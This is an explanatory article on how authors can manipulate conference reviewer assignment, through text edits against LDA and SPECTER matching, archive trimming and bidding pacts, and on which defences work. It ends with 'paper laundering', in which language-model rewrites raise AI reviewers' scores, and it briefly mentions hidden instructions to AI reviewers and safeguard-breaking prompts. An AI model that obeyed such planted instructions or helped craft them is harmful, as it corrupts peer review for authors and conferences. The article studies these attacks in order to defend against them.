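| Wanted reviewer's starting rank | 6 to 10 | 20, 101, 501 or 1,001 |
| Removing an unwanted reviewer | Tested | Not tested |
| Success with visible wording | 41%, or 67% with four times the edits | 92% to 93% from rank 101 |

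Much of the gap in success comes from the colluding reviewer. An author who edits only the abstract succeeds 32% or 49% of the time against SPECTER, depending on how the software combines similarities, which is close to the 41% for visible wording against LDA. Even this comparison is rough because the starting points differ. The author attacking SPECTER had to move the reviewer past at least 96 people, and the author attacking LDA past five at most. But 101st place among 7,900 reviewers is in the top 1.3% of the committee, while tenth place among 165 is only in the top 6.1%, so it isn't obvious which starting point is harder.

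The amount of text the system compares also matters. Adding a 30-word sentence and ten keywords lengthens a 200-word abstract by a fifth, while the 704 words it took to select a reviewer under LDA were 9% of the paper. An attack on SPECTER needs far fewer changed words, partly because conferences run it on so little text. Nobody has tested how many words an attacker would need to change if a neural network compared whole papers, or if LDA used only abstracts.

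SPECTER has a practical weakness because every conference that uses the standard version has the same public model. An attacker can therefore calculate scores exactly, whereas an attacker facing a newly trained LDA model has to guess. A fixed public LDA model would have the same weakness. Switching to the newer SPECTER2 may not help much, since Hsieh and colleagues found similar vulnerabilities in preliminary tests.

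Hsieh and colleagues also measured only rankings, without workload limits or conflicts of interest, so their success rates aren't rates of actual assignment. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a simulation of collusion between strangers, comes closer to a full test because it solves the assignment problem, but it represents archive trimming and text edits by adding 0.15 to the target pair's score. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the gain instead of working out what real edits could achieve. A fair comparison of LDA and SPECTER would need the same papers, committee and editing budget for both, with the full assignment solved each time.

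## What readers notice, which defences work and what conferences have seen

Edits that mislead the assignment software can still fail if people reading the paper notice them. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether readers notice such edits, and so did Hsieh and colleagues.

### Two studies with human readers

The team recruited 21 security researchers for the 2023 study, 15 of them doctoral students. It used seven papers in two versions, the original and one altered within the basic budget for visible changes. Each reader picked a paper and received one version without knowing which. They wrote a short review and rated the paper's organisation, comprehensibility, references, writing and formatting. Once readers could no longer change their reviews, the team asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an automated system had manipulated the paper.

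Twelve readers had an altered paper and nine had an original, and the two groups gave similar ratings. Readers flagged three papers as suspicious, but only one of these was altered, so precision was 33% and recall was 8% (one of 12 altered papers). Even the correct flag was partly luck, because the reader cited missing references and repetition, which the attack hadn't caused. The same reader had noticed the misspellings and generated sentences but took them for ordinary bad writing.

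The sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate. With one detection in 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 38%. A third of the readers had never written a review. The test covered text-level changes and look-alike characters but not hidden text. Because the edits were modest, the test doesn't show whether readers would notice edits made under the larger budgets, which allow up to four times as many changes.

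Hsieh and colleagues ran a larger study with 58 researchers who had recently reviewed for machine-learning conferences. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of two papers close to their own field, without knowing the study's purpose. Both groups read abstracts that a language model had edited. The model only paraphrased the control group's abstracts, but it edited the other group's to steer the papers towards a reviewer.

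| Reader's answer | Altered abstracts (67 reviews) | Controls (49 reviews) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lack the expertise to review this | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.65 |
| The abstract is inconsistent with the paper | 24.2% | 6.3% | 0.03 |
| The abstract is incoherent | 25.8% | 14.6% | 0.255 |

Only the difference in consistency was statistically significant. The difference in coherence may also be real, since the test had only a 27% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Readers of altered abstracts complained more often about the writing style (25.4% against 8.2%) and about things the paper never mentioned (13.6% against 4.1%). None mentioned malicious intent. Nobody had warned them to look for it, but Hsieh and colleagues point out that real reviewers get no warning either.

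The study probably makes these edits look easier to notice than they would be in practice. Nobody checked the altered abstracts, and the team changed only the abstracts, so a new theme there did not appear in the rest of the paper. The questions also directed attention to the abstract. By mistake, the team had tuned this version of the attack on the wrong year's data, and it required 12 keywords instead of ten. However, some participants may have taken part mainly for the $20 and read less carefully than a real reviewer would.

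A program chair couldn't use such complaints to find cheats. If one abstract in 100 were manipulated and reviewers complained at the rates in this study, only about 4% of the complaints about inconsistency would concern a manipulated abstract, because honest abstracts are far more common.

### Extracting the text that people see

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of the page into text, so the software gets the words that a reader sees. When Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced pdftotext with an OCR program, the encoding-level and format-level attacks failed completely, but text-level attacks worked as well as before.

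OCR took an average of 56 seconds per paper, compared with 0.14 seconds for ordinary extraction. For 10,000 papers, OCR would take about 156 processor-hours, compared with 23 minutes for ordinary extraction. A large conference could still use OCR, since 100 processors could finish the job in about an hour and a half.

OCR would stop only two of the three classes of change, but it would help more than that might suggest because all the black-box attacks in the 2023 study relied on hidden text.

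Eisenhofer and colleagues also suggest simpler checks, such as flagging unusual font encodings, removing comment boxes and looking up references in online databases. Looking up references would catch entries with inserted words, but not real ones that the author added only to attract a reviewer.

None of this protects a conference that runs SPECTER on titles and abstracts, because authors type those into a web form. Hsieh and colleagues note that the typed abstract can differ from the one in the PDF, which reviewers read more carefully. A conference could catch this by comparing the two abstracts.

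### Rules for reviewers' archives

Requiring reviewers to keep at least ten papers in their archives would make collusion much harder. With that minimum, only 19% of the attacks by Hsieh and colleagues reached the top five. Minimums of two or five papers helped less. But the requirement would also prevent honest reviewers who have changed fields from removing their old work, and newcomers may not have ten papers.

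Averaging the similarities helps only if the archive must also contain a minimum number of papers, since a reviewer could otherwise trim it to one. For conferences that prefer the maximum similarity, Hsieh and colleagues suggest the 75th percentile as a compromise. In an archive of ten papers, this lies between the third and fourth best matches, so one unusually close paper can't determine the score. An author would have to make the abstract resemble three or four of the reviewer's papers at once.

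### Leaving part of the match to chance

A conference can also limit what a successful manipulation achieves. In 2020 Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed randomised assignment, which Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, describe and extend. The software solves almost the same problem as before, but $y_{r,x}$ is now the probability that reviewer $r$ gets paper $x$, with a cap $Q$:

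$$0 \le y_{r,x} \le Q$$

It then draws the assignment at random according to these probabilities. If the cap $Q$ is 0.5, even a perfect manipulation gives the author only a 50% chance of getting the wanted reviewer. An author who resubmits a rejected paper to a second conference with the same cap gets another draw, which raises the chance of succeeding at least once to 75%.

The cap is less effective at stopping authors from excluding reviewers they don't want. It sets a maximum probability but no minimum, so an author can still reduce a reviewer's chance of assignment to zero. The cap does make this harder, because a paper that needs five reviewers at a 50% cap must spread its probability over at least ten people.

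Randomisation lowers match quality somewhat because it sometimes assigns weaker reviewers in place of better ones. Suppose a paper needs two reviewers and the four best candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Without a cap, the top two are assigned, for a total of 1.7. With a 50% cap on any reviewer's chance of assignment, each of the four has an even chance, and the expected total is 1.5, a loss of 12%. If the scores are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, the loss is only about 1%. The loss should therefore be small in crowded fields and larger in narrow specialities.

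Published accounts disagree about how much capping assignment probabilities lowers assignment quality. Hsieh and colleagues write that laboratory evaluations and several real deployments found "very little cost". *Looking for Bidding Teammates* puts the loss that Jecmen's team measured at 5–15%, although its own simulation lost only 3.2%. Cui and colleagues found losses of 0.1% to 0.8% on four datasets, but with a cap of 90%, which would still let a perfect manipulation succeed nine times in ten. We therefore can't infer the loss under a 50% cap from their figures. Differences in caps and datasets could explain much of the disagreement, and a conference could measure its own loss by trying several caps on its own scores before assigning anyone.

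Cui and colleagues report that NeurIPS used a related method in 2024 and 2025. The method gives less credit for each further increase in the probability of assigning a reviewer to a paper, which spreads the probability over more reviewers. In their tests, it reduced match quality by 1.2% to 2.2%.

### Disclosure and the search for real cases

Eisenhofer and colleagues told the developers of the Toronto system and Autobid about the attack, but their paper mentions no resulting changes. Hsieh and colleagues informed an unnamed conference platform before submitting their study. They report that the platform has since introduced safeguards based on their findings and that a major machine-learning conference has used the safeguards. They don't say which of their recommendations the platform adopted, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the safeguards give.

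Neither team reports a confirmed case of an author altering a manuscript to steer the assignment. Hsieh and colleagues say such attacks may already be happening. They also warn that a high similarity between a past paper and a reviewer is not evidence of collusion.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody does this. The reader studies suggest that reviewers wouldn't recognise an extra reference or an odd sentence in an abstract as manipulation. Hidden text would be easier to find, because a conference that has kept its old submissions could run OCR on them and look for files whose extracted text differs from the visible page.

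### Pacts between bidders

Conferences have much more direct evidence of people trying to manipulate bids. In an August 2026 letter to its community, AAAI said it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of discussions outside its platform that may have aimed to coordinate bids for its 2027 conference. It was particularly concerned about two-cycles, in which two authors review each other's papers. AAAI was still examining the reports through its ethics process and hadn't announced that anyone was guilty.

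AAAI changed its matching rules in response. The software can no longer create two-cycles from mutual bids in the two main rounds of assignment. Two-cycles without mutual bids can arise naturally in small fields, so the software penalises them heavily but doesn't forbid them. The program committee will check the reviews in any remaining cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. Sanctions range from rejecting papers without review to bans of several years.

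Banning two-cycles barely lowers match quality. In one test by Cui and colleagues, a penalty on them removed all 101 and reduced match quality by about 0.2%. But a ban may not prevent much collusion. In the simulation in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, 31% of bids by two-person pacts led to the intended assignment without a ban, and 26% did with one. Often only one partner is assigned the other's paper, which isn't a two-cycle. That partner can still write a favourable review and expect the favour to be returned at the next conference. A ring of three people also avoids two-cycles.

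The same paper documents public posts in which strangers look for "bidding teammates". It quotes them only in paraphrase and leaves out the names of platforms and conferences, so readers can't check them. Its main contribution is an explanation of how such pacts could hold together. Someone who has received a partner's paper gains nothing directly by praising it, because the partner decides separately what to write in return. In a single round, both should therefore review honestly, and the pact shouldn't form in the first place. It can survive if the partners expect to deal with each other again and care enough about future rounds:

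$$\delta \ge \frac{d\pi + c_e}{b} + \frac{c_b}{\rho b}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight a partner gives to the next round, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is the value of receiving a favourable review. Writing a favourable review takes effort $c_e$ and leads to a sanction $\pi$ with probability $d$. Bidding on the partner's paper reduces the bidder's payoff by $c_b$ and leads to an assignment with probability $\rho$.

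For example, let $b = 1$, $d\pi = 0.1$, $c_b = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.5$. If writing a convincing review takes a lot of effort ($c_e = 0.4$), the pact holds only if $\delta$ is at least 0.6. If a language model reduces the effort to 0.08, a $\delta$ of 0.28 is enough. In the paper's simulation, the same reduction raised the share of people who could sustain a pact from 68% to 92%. Those percentages depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, but the direction of the effect follows from the formula.

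Randomised assignment works against pacts by lowering $\rho$, which raises the threshold. It also makes cheating on a partner harder to spot, because a reviewer who never receives the partner's paper may have bid and been unlucky, or may not have bid at all. In the simulation, it cut the success rate of the most elaborate strategy, which combined collusive bids with edits to the text, from 67% to 31%.

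Detecting pacts from the bids is difficult because honest experts also bid on papers in their own field. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* tested four kinds of detector, and the best F1 score was 0.32, where 1 would mean finding every colluder without a false accusation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a conference in which a language model played 140 reviewers. One detector caught 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 people. A stricter one flagged about four people on average, about three of them colluders, missing most of the group.

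In the same simulation, coordinated bids raised the share of target papers assigned to at least one colluder from 28–30% to 72–77%. Colluders then scored those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the honest reviewers of the same papers. These assignment rates may be lower at many real conferences, because the simulation gave bids a lot of weight. The strongest bid added four points to the score used to assign reviewers, while a perfect text match added only one.

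### When a language model writes the review

Manipulating reviewer assignment affects who reads a paper, but if a language model writes the review, an author can also try to influence the verdict through the paper's wording. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector's estimate that models wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026.

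They tested what they call paper laundering on 60 randomly chosen submissions to that conference. An AI reviewer first scored each paper. A language model then used the paper's source file and the AI review to rewrite the whole paper in a single pass, without adding experiments. The AI reviewer scored the new version, and the team compared the two scores. They repeated this for all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models.

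Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination, although some individual scores fell. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. One of the four prompts included an instruction to try to break the AI reviewer's safeguards, but the others also raised scores. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

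The rewritten papers may simply have been better, but Baumann and colleagues reply that most of the changes were stylistic. Cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust" became more common. Some edits changed the content, mostly by adding interpretations that the results didn't support. This suggests the AI reviewers were rewarding something other than scientific quality, but counting words can't rule out that the papers also became clearer. To find out, human experts would have to score both versions without knowing which was which.

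The experiment also gave the rewriting model the AI reviewer's comments. A real author wouldn't have the conference's review in advance, but could ask a similar model for one. AI reviewers' scores correlated more closely with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15), so a practice review could be a useful guide. Newer models may be harder to influence than those tested.

The effect on a decision depends on how many reviews come from models. A gain of 0.45 in the score a model gives raises a paper's average by only about 0.11 if a model writes one of its four reviews, but by the full 0.45 if models write all four. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases partly cancel out because different people make different mistakes, whereas the same rewriting method raised scores from all three models they tested.
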